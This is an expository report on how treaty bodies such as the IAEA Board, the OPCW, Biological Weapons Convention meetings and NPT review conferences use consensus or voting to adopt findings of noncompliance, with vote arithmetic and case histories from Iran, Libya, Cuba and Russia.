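# Consensus and Voting in Findings of Treaty Noncompliance

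## Findings of noncompliance and the rules for voting on them

A finding of noncompliance is a treaty body's formal decision that a state has broken its obligations under the treaty. In arms control, that body is usually a council of other member states and rarely a court. The delegates vote as their governments instruct and may represent allies or rivals of the state they are judging.

Some of these councils can act only if no member objects. Others need a majority, and they differ on whether abstentions count. In trade disputes, a ruling stands unless every member agrees to reject it. The same evidence and the same opinions among members can therefore lead to a finding in one organisation but not in another.

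### From inspectors' report to finding and referral

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects civilian nuclear programmes to check that states do not divert material to weapons. Its executive organ, the Board of Governors, is a council of 35 member states that runs the agency between meetings of the General Conference, to which all members belong. Under the IAEA's Statute, the outgoing Board designates the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects the other 22 by region.

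The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague does similar work for the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans both possession and use of these weapons. The full membership elects 41 states to its Executive Council for two-year terms. Article VIII of the convention divides the seats among regions and, as a rule, reserves 16 of them for the states with the largest chemical industries in their region.

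The UN Security Council is separate from both organisations and, unlike them, can order sanctions or the use of force. According to the United Nations' *Voting System*, a decision on anything other than procedure needs yes votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

The nuclear and chemical councils thus both favour states that have a lot of the relevant technology. These states are also well placed to misuse it, so an accused state or a close partner may well sit on the council that judges the case.

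A case normally starts with inspectors. Whether a state has broken a treaty is a legal and political question. In *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2019) explains that inspectors must first turn it into technical questions that a site visit or a laboratory can answer, using accepted methods with known margins of error. According to Trapp, a chemist who spent 13 years in the OPCW's secretariat, the staff must make sure that their facts bear on the accusation, but the states on the Executive Council decide whether those facts amount to a breach.

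Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute sets out the full procedure for nuclear cases. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who sends the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy at once any noncompliance "which it finds to have occurred", and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. If the state does not correct the noncompliance within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials the state has received. The IAEA's heaviest penalty is suspension of membership rights. Only the General Conference can impose it, on the Board's recommendation and by a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, against a state that has "persistently violated" its commitments.

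Referral, a separate decision to report a finding to another body, follows less automatically than the Statute's wording suggests. Under the Statute, the Board "shall report" the finding, and the VCDNP (2022), a non-proliferation research centre in Vienna, treats this as an obligation, but the Statute sets no deadline. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* divides the procedure into steps and notes that the last three can come in sequence or all at once.

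In Iran's case, the finding of noncompliance and the referral to the UN Security Council came almost fifteen months apart. The IAEA Board found Iran in noncompliance on 12 June 2025, after years of investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. The resolution, quoted in the Saudi Gazette, already described the matter as raising questions "within the competence of the United Nations Security Council", but it did not refer the case there. The Board did so in another resolution on 9 September 2026, as Murphy (2026) reported in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Opponents of a finding therefore get a second chance to keep it from reaching the Security Council.

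The Chemical Weapons Convention is vaguer about who pronounces a breach, since it doesn't expressly give any one organ that power. The Executive Council considers "cases of non-compliance", consults the state and can ask it to redress the situation within a set time. It can then take the matter to the Conference of the States Parties, and in cases of "particular gravity and urgency" it must go directly to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. Under Article XII, the Conference may restrict or suspend the rights of a state that ignores the Council's request, but it cannot expel the state, because Article VIII rules out loss of membership. Trapp recalls that some negotiators wanted each government to judge compliance for itself, while others expected the Council to do it. He infers that the Council has the power to declare a breach because the negotiators let it vote without first seeking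 consensus, which the Conference must do. He also gives the usual explanation for this difference, which is that suspected breaches call for prompt decisions and insisting on consensus could easily block them.

### What each rule asks for

A body adopts a decision by consensus when it takes no vote and no state present formally objects. The World Trade Organization (WTO) defines consensus this way in its rules for trade disputes. Unlike unanimity, consensus does not require any state to express support. According to opinions of UN lawyers collected in a note by the secretariat of the UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2007), a government can dislike a text, put its reservations on the record and still allow its adoption. A government that declares it is taking no part counts as absent.

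Unanimity requires a vote in which all the states counted vote yes. Organisations differ on which states they count. The UNCITRAL note uses a loose version, in which abstentions don't block a decision as long as no state votes no. Under a strict version, a single abstention blocks it. A reluctant government can let a consensus decision pass by staying silent, but under strict unanimity it must either vote yes or block the decision.

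Delegates have argued over whether one objection is enough to block consensus. In March 2013 a UN conference had to adopt the Arms Trade Treaty by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. DIPúblico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* reports that Mexico, with support from Nigeria, Japan and several Latin American states, proposed adopting the text anyway, arguing that the UN had no established definition of consensus. Russia called this a manipulation. The conference president took the view that one state could block consensus and declared that there was none. Days later the General Assembly, which can vote, adopted the same treaty by 154 to 3 with 23 abstentions.

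Where a body's rules provide for voting, any member that objects to consensus is in effect asking for a vote, and the body must then hold one, according to the legal opinions in the UNCITRAL note. Consensus in such a body is customary but not required, so an objection does not by itself defeat the decision. Where consensus is the only permitted method, each member has a veto. The IAEA and the OPCW can both vote, though both have long preferred consensus, according to Fyhr (2024), in *Steering the Atoms for Peace and Development*, and the OPCW itself.

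Two variants of consensus change who can block a finding. Consensus minus one requires the agreement of every state except the accused, which can protest but cannot stop the finding. Under reverse consensus, also known as negative consensus, a finding stands unless every member agrees to reject it. The WTO applies this rule to the rulings of its dispute panels, and METI, Japan's trade ministry, explains that the requested action goes ahead unless all the members present object to it. Rejecting a ruling therefore requires the agreement of the state that won the case.

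The effect of a majority rule depends on which states it counts. "Present and voting" counts only states that vote yes or no. A simple majority of those present and voting means more yes votes than no votes, and under the General Assembly rules in the UNCITRAL note, a tie defeats the proposal. A two-thirds majority of those present and voting requires at least two yes votes for every no vote. Two-thirds of all members is much harder to reach because the threshold stays fixed however many states attend, so an abstention or absence has the same effect as a no vote.

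The IAEA Board makes findings of noncompliance by a simple majority of those present and voting, a lower threshold than the two-thirds it needs for its budget. The OPCW's Executive Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 of 41. The OPCW's Conference must first try for consensus. If that fails, it must wait 24 hours while the chair looks for a compromise, and can then decide by two-thirds of those present and voting.

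Any of these rules can be combined with recusal, the exclusion of a state from the vote on its own case. The UN Charter contains a limited form of recusal, under which a party to a dispute must abstain when the Security Council makes decisions under the Charter's chapter on the peaceful settlement of disputes.

All the rules so far give each state one vote. Weighted voting gives some states more votes than others, for instance according to their financial contributions. A concurrent majority rule requires a majority in each of two or more groups of states, either in addition to an overall majority or instead of one. The Security Council's rule is similar, since it requires nine votes in total and the agreement of one group, the permanent members.

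### Nine for, two against, four abstaining

Suppose a council of 15 states votes on a draft finding, with nine in favor, two against and four abstaining. The two opponents would formally object if the chair sought consensus. For each rule that counts states equally, the table gives the result and the blocking minority (the smallest group of states that can stop a decision).

| Rule | Result | Smallest group that can block |
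|---|---|---|
| Simple majority, present and voting | Passes: 9 of 11 votes cast | 8 if all 15 vote; 6 if four abstain |
| Two-thirds, present and voting | Passes: 8 of 11 needed | 6 if all 15 vote; 4 if four abstain |
| Two-thirds of all members | Fails: 10 needed | 6, by voting no, abstaining or staying away |
| Unanimity | Fails | 1 |
| Consensus | Fails | 1, by objecting |
| Consensus minus one | Fails | 1, other than the accused |
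| Reverse consensus | Stands | All 15 |

The states' opinions are the same in every row. If every state votes, blocking a finding under a simple majority rule takes eight states, which is itself a majority, while under consensus a single state can block it, and that state may be the one accused of noncompliance.

When a 15-member council votes nine to two for a finding of noncompliance, with four abstentions, the outcome depends more on the abstainers than on the opponents. If the finding needs two-thirds of all members, it fails by one vote and would pass if one abstainer voted yes. If it needs two-thirds of those present and voting, it passes, and three of the four abstainers would have to vote no to defeat it, making the vote nine to five. A government can abstain to avoid offending either side, but when the rule counts all members, abstaining has the same effect as voting against the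 finding.

Even if the accused state is one of the two opponents, excluding it does not allow the finding to pass. Consensus minus one fails because the other opponent objects. Recusal leaves 14 states, and two-thirds of 14 is nine and a third, so the finding still needs ten votes and has only nine.

In the Security Council, which also has 15 members, nine votes would be exactly enough if neither opponent was a permanent member. The table omits weighted votes and concurrent majorities because their outcome depends on how each state voted.

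### The cost of a hard rule and of an easy one

If the voting rule is hard to satisfy, breaches go without a formal finding. For about its first 15 years, the OPCW's Executive Council worked essentially by consensus, although its rules let it vote. Trapp reports that it delayed or avoided decisions whenever it could not reach consensus, a practice observers called a "culture of deferral".

A rule that makes findings easy to adopt has a different drawback, which is that the accused state and its allies reject them. When the IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026, Iran's mission complained that the Board had "nonconsensually adopted" a political resolution. According to the UN legal opinions in the UNCITRAL note, a decision has the same status whether a body reaches it by vote or by consensus, so the complaint is legally weak. It has more political force because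 enforcement may depend on the states that voted no. Russia and China opposed the referral, and Murphy judged concrete action by the Security Council unlikely because both hold vetoes there.

Treaty drafters have to decide how many states, and which ones, must agree before a treaty body may declare that a member has broken the rules. Those drafting a treaty on advanced AI would have to decide this too, and the states that could be accused would probably include some of the most powerful in the world.

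## Consensus in the Vienna bodies and how often they vote

The IAEA Board can find a state in noncompliance by a simple majority, but for most of its history its members have tried to avoid voting. They negotiate until nobody objects to the text and vote only if that fails, a practice diplomats call the "Vienna spirit". Fyhr, a nuclear counsellor at Finland's mission in Vienna, describes it as the cornerstone of decision-making in the city's UN organisations.

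The practice of consensus is older than the IAEA. Twelve states drafted the agency's Statute in Washington in 1956, and *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew 2026) reports from the archives that some of them announced reservations but none blocked the text. The first Board kept up the practice only briefly. According to Fischer's history of the agency's first forty years, published by the IAEA in 1997, the Cold War soon made it hard for the governors to agree on any important policy. Several governors also mistrusted the Director General and began to supervise him in detail. The Board met 84 times between October 1957 and July 1958, and held long debates on matters such as the promotion of one junior officer.

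Consensus returned in the 1960s. Fischer partly credits Sigvard Eklund, the Swedish Director General from 1961 to 1981, under whom the number of Board meetings fell to 10 or 12 a year. He gives much more credit to the United States and the Soviet Union, which got on better after the Cuban missile crisis. The two agreed that the agency's main job was safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check whether states divert nuclear material, and states that disagreed were too weak to challenge them.

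Many developing countries also had no diplomats in Vienna and left their Board seats empty. A decision passes by consensus if no state in the room objects, so some of the harmony that older diplomats remember probably came from the absence of states that might have disagreed. Findlay (2012), in *Unleashing the Nuclear Watchdog*, a study of how to reform the agency, is sceptical of such nostalgia and points to the disputes over Israel and South Africa in the early 1980s.

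### How the Board reaches a text nobody opposes

Most of the work of building consensus happens before the Board meets. Eklund told his staff to consult governments widely and to bring forward only proposals they would accept. In 1982 the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, the United States pulled out of most IAEA activities, and consensus was again in danger. The Board's chair at the time, Ambassador Keblúšek of Czechoslovakia, got the governors to negotiate informally on disputed items, so that each knew the others' positions before the formal debate. Fischer credits him with restoring the practice of consensus.

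The General Conference's main committee, the Committee of the Whole, similarly tries to reach consensus on draft resolutions before sending them to the plenary (VCDNP 2024). If it fails, it may not send a resolution at all. Findlay notes that in 2011 delegates could not agree on the annual safeguards resolution and postponed it.

Much of the bargaining is about wording, and phrases that members have accepted before are hard to remove. In September 2004 American diplomats tried to strike the usual description of the agency as "professional and impartial" from a draft on Iran. Findlay calls the attempt churlish and thinks they wanted to humiliate the Director General, Mohamed ElBaradei. Chairs also rely on precedents, which according to Fyhr have no clear legal status in the Board but have a lot of influence in practice.

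If nobody objects when the talks end, the chair either declares the decision adopted or sums up the discussion, usually in words the members have already seen. Such a summary can settle a case without a resolution. In November 2004, the Board used one to deal with South Korea's undeclared experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation. The summary expressed serious concern but made no finding of noncompliance.

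Some talks on enlarging the Board have ended without agreement. In 1977, governors from Africa, the Middle East and South Asia proposed five more seats for their regions, but the proposal did not win agreement. A consultative group discussed adding seats from 1994, and its chair concluded that no proposal had enough support for the group to make a recommendation. The General Conference approved an enlargement in 1999, but Mayhew reports that it has still not entered into force.

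Any governor can ask for a vote, and if all 35 members vote, 18 are enough to adopt a draft. Once the sponsors have 18 firm promises, the remaining governments can agree not to object in exchange for changes in the wording, or they can force a vote and lose. Until then, the sponsors have to give way. Everybody in the consultations therefore estimates how a vote would go, even if one is never held.

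Members sometimes estimate openly how a vote would go. In 2025 the OPCW, which is based in The Hague but shares the Vienna bodies' tradition of consensus, had to choose a new Director-General from eleven candidates. Its Executive Council avoided a formal vote by holding informal straw polls, and took ten rounds to agree on Sabrina Dallafior Matter of Switzerland, according to *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), published by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW.

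### What governments get out of it, and what it costs

States without a seat on the Board gain a good deal from consensus. In 1990 the Board affirmed that every IAEA member could participate fully in its main committees, and told the committees to aim for consensus recommendations. Fischer observes that this nearly erased the distinction between participants who could vote and those who couldn't.

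Consensus spares states with a seat a public choice between powerful friends. FDD's *OPCW Member States Must Counter Russian Obstruction* (2021), a memo from a Washington think tank that wants a harder line on Russia, urges Western governments to call votes at the OPCW because a vote forces each state to go on record. *Is the IAEA Board up to the job* (Rauf, 2024) gives an example of the possible consequences. Rauf, who joined the Director General's office in 2002 as head of verification and security policy, writes that one government, under severe outside pressure, recalled and dismissed its ambassador, who was then chairing the Board, because the delegation had abstained on a safeguards resolution. He gives no names, so the story is hard to check.

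Consensus also benefits the majority. Inspectors need access to sites that the accused state controls. When its allies have let a critical text pass, that state has less reason to think they will protect it if it refuses access.

Consensus can limit the money available for inspections, as the IAEA's budget shows. The Statute requires a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, but by custom the Board does not vote on the budget. Developing countries use their weight in the negotiations to link money for inspections to money for technical aid. According to Fischer, the target for aid rose substantially after 1980, while the regular budget for safeguards stayed frozen in real terms. The inspectorate came to depend on earmarked grants from interested governments and on experts they lent free of charge, which Fischer thought detracted from its independence. A vote might not have changed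 the outcome, though, because supporters of a bigger safeguards budget would have needed a two-thirds majority, and Fischer says that a large majority of members wanted to keep safeguards and aid in balance.

### The test ban commission

The treaty that bans all nuclear test explosions is not in force because several states that must ratify it have not done so. Since 1996 a Preparatory Commission of all the signatories, based in Vienna, has been building the treaty's network of monitoring stations. Under CTBTO's *Rules of Procedure* (2010), which put the Vienna spirit in writing, the commission's members should take all decisions by consensus. If that fails, they follow much the same steps as the OPCW's Conference, with a 24-hour delay and then a two-thirds vote on matters of substance. Questions of procedure need only a simple majority. If members disagree about which kind of question they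 face, they treat it as one of substance unless two-thirds decide otherwise. The resolution that set up the commission, which CTBTO (2022) reproduces, already contained the 24-hour delay.

For 24 years the commission rarely used the second half of this procedure. PassBlue's *Bickering at the Nuclear Test-Ban Organization Reflects Global Hardening* (2020) reports that its members took their first controversial decision by a two-thirds majority on 19 October 2020. They had to decide which of 25 countries in arrears should get their votes back before the election of a new executive secretary. After months of talks, members rejected a proposal to restore all 25 and a Russian list of 15, and approved a Canadian list of nine. Russia's ambassador, Mikhail Ulyanov, called the result politically motivated, but also said it would restore a normal situation and that it was time to hear the candidates.

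The commission's long record of consensus is weak evidence about findings of noncompliance. Because the treaty is not in force, the commission's members have had no violations to judge. They have argued about money and posts, on which they can usually trade concessions.

### Counting the votes

There appears to be no complete published count of votes in the IAEA Board. Fyhr writes that the Vienna spirit has come under growing strain and that the Board votes more often than it used to, but he gives no figures. The table lists votes mentioned in histories, news reports and mission statements, so its count is a minimum. It omits some periods entirely, including 2012 to 2021, when the Board did vote, for example on Iran in June 2020.

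| Period | Safeguards cases | Ukraine | Other matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–1990 | None named | None | Representation of China and East Germany; rules on technical aid; South Africa (1977, 1979); Israel's attack on an Iraqi reactor (1981) |
| 1991–1997 | Iraq; North Korea | None | None named |
| 2005–early 2012 | Iran, several times; Syria | None | Proposals for nuclear fuel banks; ballots for Director General (2009) |
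| 2022–September 2026 | Iran, at least 8 times | At least 4 resolutions | None named |

The entries up to 1997 come from Fischer, and most of those for 2005 to 2012 come from Findlay, who dates the Board's first vote "in years" to 2005. Ballots for Director General are a separate category because governments expect to vote when there are several candidates. These ballots can still fail to produce a winner, as in 2009, when Yukiya Amano of Japan fell one vote short of the two-thirds he needed, according to Electricity Forum's *IAEA fails to elect new head*. The Board reopened the race, and Amano eventually won.

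Fyhr lists three resolutions on Ukraine in 2022 alone. Russia has long held a seat on the Board, so consensus on texts about its own invasion was always unlikely. Babel's *The US, Russia vote against IAEA resolution* reports another from 2026, the first that the United States voted against.

Iran accounts for most of the recent votes. The Board voted on it in June and November 2022 and then twice a year from 2024 to 2026. The first of these resolutions passed by 30 votes to 2 with 3 abstentions, according to *IAEA Board Votes to Criticize Iran on Uranium Traces*. A government may prefer not to hold a vote even when it is sure of winning. Al-Monitor's *US joins Europeans in rare censure of Iran at UN nuclear watchdog* (2024) reports that after November 2022 the Board did not censure Iran again until June 2024, when the Biden administration was still worried that a rebuke would backfire.

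Support had shrunk by then. The June 2024 vote was 20 to 2 with 12 abstentions (USIP 2024, *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*), and the vote that November was 19 to 3 (Erlanger 2024, *U.N. Watchdog Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program Secrecy*). In November 2025, after its June finding of noncompliance, the Board demanded information about Iran's enriched uranium and bombed sites (Mandl 2025, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding answers and access from Iran*). The June 2026 vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions (Iran Daily, *Iran vows to protect own rights against 'flawed' IAEA resolution*), and the September vote on referral to the Security Council was 23 to 3 with 8 abstentions (Al-Monitor 2026). All four tallies are comfortable majorities, but none reaches the 24 votes needed for two-thirds of all 35 members.

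The table supports Fyhr's claim, but it does not show consensus declining steadily from an early high point. The Board voted on several disputes in the 1970s and early 1980s, rarely in the years before 2005, and often again after that. In 2012 Findlay was already describing a rise in divisive votes. Even the recent figures come to only about three resolutions a year, and the Board holds five regular meetings annually. The votes are concentrated in a few disputes, mostly over Iran and Ukraine, while the budget still passes by consensus.

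At the OPCW the change was more abrupt. In a memo, FDD counted 29 recorded votes between October 2018 and March 2021, 15 in the Conference of all members and 14 in the Executive Council. That is about one a month, whereas the Council had previously worked essentially by consensus for some 15 years. FDD blames Russia, which was shielding Syria and itself from investigation. The count omits votes before October 2018 because the two organs did not publish voting results until then. One such vote was in April 2018, when the Council rejected a Russian proposal for a joint inquiry with Britain into the Salisbury poisoning by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions. There is no comparable count for the years since March 2021.

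Disputes over chemical attacks also spread to routine business. FDD says Russia and its supporters tried to stop the OPCW from passing budgets and even agendas. According to Germany's Permanent Representation, the 2026/27 budget was the first since 2018 that members agreed by consensus. At the same session, the Council agreed by consensus to speed up the destruction of chemical weapons in Syria. By then Syria had a new government and was no longer resisting the inspectors.

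### Findings that nobody opposed

One argument for the Vienna spirit is that every state, including the accused, will respect a finding adopted without objection. A less flattering explanation for consensus is that governments compromise because they would otherwise lose a vote, in which case consensus works only where the rules allow voting. Findings of noncompliance adopted without a vote should help in choosing between these two explanations.

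The IAEA Board found only six states in noncompliance between 1991 and 2011. It voted on Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria, and decided the cases of Romania and Libya without a vote.

In 1992 the government that had replaced Nicolae Ceaușescu's dictatorship in Romania asked the IAEA to inspect, and the agency learned that Romanian scientists had secretly separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1985. The Board reported the breach to the Security Council for information. Libya announced in December 2003 that it was giving up a secret nuclear weapons programme, and let inspectors in. In its resolution of 10 March 2004 the Board found that Libya had been in noncompliance, commended it for correcting its breaches, and again informed the Security Council without asking it to act.

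Everyone respected both findings, which fits the first explanation. But Romania and Libya had admitted the facts before the Board met, so they had no reason to object and their allies had no reason to defend them. Their cooperation came before the consensus, so the consensus can't have caused it. A better test would be a state that denied the charge, saw the Board find against it without a vote, and then complied, but the IAEA's record contains no such case.

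Between 2003 and 2005, the IAEA Board passed a series of critical resolutions on Iran without a vote, and none of them contained a formal finding of noncompliance. Findlay cites an international commission that accused the agency of delaying the finding for three years out of concern about the consequences. ElBaradei answered that he had to treat Iran as innocent until proven guilty. The need for consensus was therefore not the only cause of the delay, but it made waiting easier because members could agree on criticism as long as they left the finding out.

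Britain, France and Germany ended this in September 2005 by putting a finding to the Board. Findlay writes that there is evidence they surprised the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of mostly developing countries, which had to vote before it could start its usual consultations. Only Venezuela voted against. Evidently, many governments that would not have proposed a finding themselves were willing to let one pass.

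Pressure can also keep a matter from reaching a vote. Rauf recalls that powerful states got a draft finding of noncompliance dropped in a case about undeclared nuclear activities in a country he describes only as "nuclear-dependent". Such a case does not appear in a count of votes, and from outside it looks the same as one in which the governors saw no breach. Infrequent votes may therefore reflect either agreement on the Board or disputes already settled in private.

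The evidence favours the second explanation for contested cases, with one large qualification: the Board's majority rule has not changed since 1957, so it cannot explain why the Board voted often in some periods and hardly at all in others. Relations among the great powers explain more of that variation. The decades Fischer describes as quiet were those in which Washington and Moscow wanted the same thing from the agency. Being able to vote matters most when the two disagree. Russia and China voted against Iran resolutions in June 2022, June and November 2024 and June 2026, and all of them passed. All would have failed in a body where one objection can block a decision, as in some of the disarmament forums in Geneva.

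## How single states block findings in Geneva and in treaty review conferences

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 forbids states from developing, making or stockpiling germs and toxins as weapons. It has no inspectors and no executive body that could outvote an accused state, as the IAEA Board can. A state that suspects another of cheating can ask for a meeting of all the parties or complain to the UN Security Council. States have called such a meeting twice, in 1997 and 2022, and neither meeting produced a finding.

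### What the convention offers an accuser

Article V of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention obliges the parties to consult one another about any problem. Review conferences, at which the parties assess the treaty about every five years, later added a procedure for doing so. According to The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), the accusing state applies to the treaty's depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which must hold an informal meeting within 30 days and the formal one within 60. The legal expert Jozef Goldblat saw the weakness of Article V as early as 1972. *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation* (Zanders, 2023) quotes his view that consultation is "redundant" between friendly nations and "inoperative" between countries at war.

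Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention lets a party that "finds" another in breach complain to the Security Council, which "may" then investigate. The article mentions no finding other than the accuser's. The other parties have no say, and no clause brings the case back to them afterwards. Zanders notes that no party used Article VI before 2022. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining the convention, and as a permanent member of the Council it could have vetoed any investigation.

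### Cuba's accusation, 1997

On 21 October 1996 an American fumigation aircraft flew over Cuba, with permission, on its way to Colombia. Two months later Cuban officials found *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, in the province of Matanzas, and Cuba accused the United States of releasing it. The United States answered that the pilot had seen a Cuban airliner below him and let off smoke to mark his position. It later called the charge "deliberate disinformation". Cuba then asked Russia to convene a consultative meeting.

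The parties met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August 1997 under a British chairman, Ian Soutar. Cuba wanted an investigation, but the United States objected that it had already explained the facts. The meeting did not pursue the request. In *News Reports*, Soutar says that both the flight and the infestation were clear, but that the meeting could not establish a "formal, causal link" between them.

The BWC *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records only that some parties thought the meeting had not had time to resolve everything, and that others thought holding it had fulfilled the duty to consult. Twelve states then submitted written comments. In December Soutar told all parties that "it has not proved possible to reach a definitive conclusion", and blamed the technical complexity and the passage of time.

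Zanders argues that more time or better science would have made no difference, because both Cuba and the United States had to agree to any conclusion. That is probably right, but the evidence was also thin, and a council with the power to vote might well have failed to reach a finding too. Consensus protected both sides, since the United States could block a finding against itself and Cuba could stop the meeting from declaring the United States innocent. Cuba dropped the matter, and The Trench judges that the meeting worked well as a way of managing the conflict.

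### Russia's accusation, 2022

In June 2022, less than four months after invading Ukraine, Russia sent the United States questions about American-funded laboratories there, which it said were doing military research. It wanted answers within ten days. The United States replied that the attached documents were unreadable and asked for better copies. Russia refused, and on 29 June it requested a consultative meeting.

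Delegates from 89 parties attended the closed sessions in August and September. Russia presented its charges, and Ukraine and the United States replied. The United States argued that much of its aid was the peaceful cooperation the convention encourages. Zanders, who has long advised the Belgian and EU delegations, reports that the Russians kept raising new issues. On the first day of the main session, they were already collecting co-sponsors for a statement deploring the outcome.

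The BWC Formal Consultative Meeting's *Final report* (2022) states the result in one sentence: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting." The parties, including Russia, adopted that report by consensus.

They may also have had the option of a vote. In 1991 a review conference decided that a consultative meeting that could not reach consensus should follow the review conferences' rule on decisions. Under that rule, set out in *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, a vote on a matter of substance is delayed by 48 hours and then needs two-thirds of the states present and voting, provided they make up a majority of all the states taking part. The 2022 meeting used the rules of the 2016 review conference, which probably kept this clause.

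If so, a text rejecting Russia's charges would have needed at least 45 yes votes from the 89 parties. *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, reports that eight other states gave Russia limited support and more than five times as many backed the United States and Ukraine. Those 40-plus states would easily have made up two-thirds of the votes cast if the rest abstained, but they might have fallen short of 45. The official report mentions no vote. Zanders's statement that conclusions under Article V require consensus seems to describe the parties' habit more than their rules.

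Russia next used Article VI. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of the Security Council's 15 members and given it less than a month to investigate and report. On 2 November, Russia and China voted for the draft; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against; and all ten elected members abstained. The elected members had agreed to abstain, so the draft could get at most five of the nine votes it needed. Several explained that an accuser who has failed to convince one body should not bring the same evidence to another.

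Russia clearly lost the vote, but the result did not clear the accused. Weeks later Russia kept any mention of the two outcomes out of the BWC review conference's final document, and the parties issued no joint assessment of the treaty. In August 2023 Russia argued that its questions were still pending because the consultative meeting had not reached consensus, and that it could restart the procedure whenever it liked. The consensus rule thus helped the accuser keep its allegation open, even though the UN's disarmament office had repeatedly said it knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine. Most accounts of consensus focus instead on guilty states that escape a finding.

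### The working group on strengthening the convention

The 2022 BWC review conference set up a working group to propose improvements, including ways to check compliance. The group's mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), requires it to adopt its report by consensus. It failed to do so in December 2025 (Guthrie, 2025) and continued its work into 2026. The February session ended with only a procedural report. In *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026), Guthrie complained that "just a few delegations" were holding up progress.

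CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two states that had objected in recent sessions, but its account of the August session shows the United States objecting too, sometimes alone. The United States resisted letting donors that are not parties, such as the EU, pay into a fund for technical aid. It alone refused to join a consensus on wording about geography and gender in the choice of scientific experts. By the second day, delegates had agreed on 90.6 per cent of the text, but their agreement to each paragraph was conditional on later agreement on the whole.

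The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had to set aside the especially divisive question of how far the proposed new bodies should work by consensus. A state that objects to majority decisions can use the consensus rule in the current talks to keep them out of those bodies. The last scheduled session opened on 7 December 2026 and had five days to finish. UN Secretary-General António Guterres reminded the session that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

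### Review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has 191 parties. It allows five of them to keep nuclear weapons for now and forbids the rest to acquire any. Every five years or so, a review conference tries to agree on a final document about how well states have kept their promises. The rules permit a two-thirds vote as a last resort, much as in the BWC, but no conference has adopted a final document that way.

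One state's objection is enough to block the final document of a Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) review conference. In 2015 the United States blocked the document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia blocked it over references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian troops had occupied. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) describes both cases in its report on the 2026 conference, the third in a row to end without an agreed document.

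The 2026 conference came almost a year after the IAEA Board had found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement. Many states wanted to express concern about that finding. By the last draft, the passage on Iran contained only a statement that it "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on keeping this statement, but Iran rejected it and complained that the draft no longer included a condemnation of American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that there was no consensus and did not put the text forward. "No one [state] blocked consensus," he said, since he had never asked for a decision.

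Viet avoided a public confrontation by withholding the text, but this also left no formal record of which states would have objected. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that he then proposed a procedural text on improving the reviews, and that Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well. With three states opposed, it would have failed even under a consensus-minus-one rule.

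The threat of an objection had already shaped the draft. It shrank from 13 pages to eight, and in the final round it lost paragraphs on North Korea's nuclear weapons and on safety at Zaporizhzhia, apparently because Russia objected. The five recognised nuclear powers, despite their disagreements, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Even if the conference had adopted a final document, it might have contained little about any state's compliance. The conference's failure did not undo the IAEA's finding, which a majority of the Board had adopted and no review conference can cancel.

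The prospect of a vote can produce agreement, as it did among the NPT parties in 1995. They had to decide how long to extend the treaty, which required a majority decision on the question. More than 100 states sponsored a proposal to extend it indefinitely. The opponents could see that they would lose, and the conference adopted the extension without a vote.

### The Conference on Disarmament and the test ban

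The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva that negotiates arms control treaties, cannot decide anything by vote. Its rules require consensus for every decision, including the programme of work it must agree on each year. It produced the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992. The last treaty it negotiated was the nuclear test ban in 1996, which it could not adopt because it lacked consensus.

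In 2009 the members of the Conference on Disarmament agreed on a programme that included talks on banning the production of nuclear material for bombs. Pakistan then blocked the practical arrangements for starting the talks, because a ban would have locked in India's larger stockpile. The Conference does not judge whether states comply with treaties, so it has no findings to block. But a state can indirectly affect later findings by using its veto there to keep an unwelcome compliance procedure out of a new treaty.

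The test ban treaty shows how supporters can bypass such a veto. By the summer of 1996, after two and a half years of talks, nearly all the members could accept the chairman's text. India rejected it because it wanted the nuclear powers to commit to a timetable for disarmament. It also objected that the treaty would enter into force only after 44 named states, including India, had ratified it. In August, India blocked the Conference from adopting the text and from sending it to the UN General Assembly as the Conference's work.

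But any UN member can propose a resolution in the Assembly, which decides by vote. Australia submitted the same text there under its own name. On 10 September 1996 the Assembly adopted it by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions. The treaty opened for signature two weeks later. Supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty also took their text to the Assembly for a vote in 2013.

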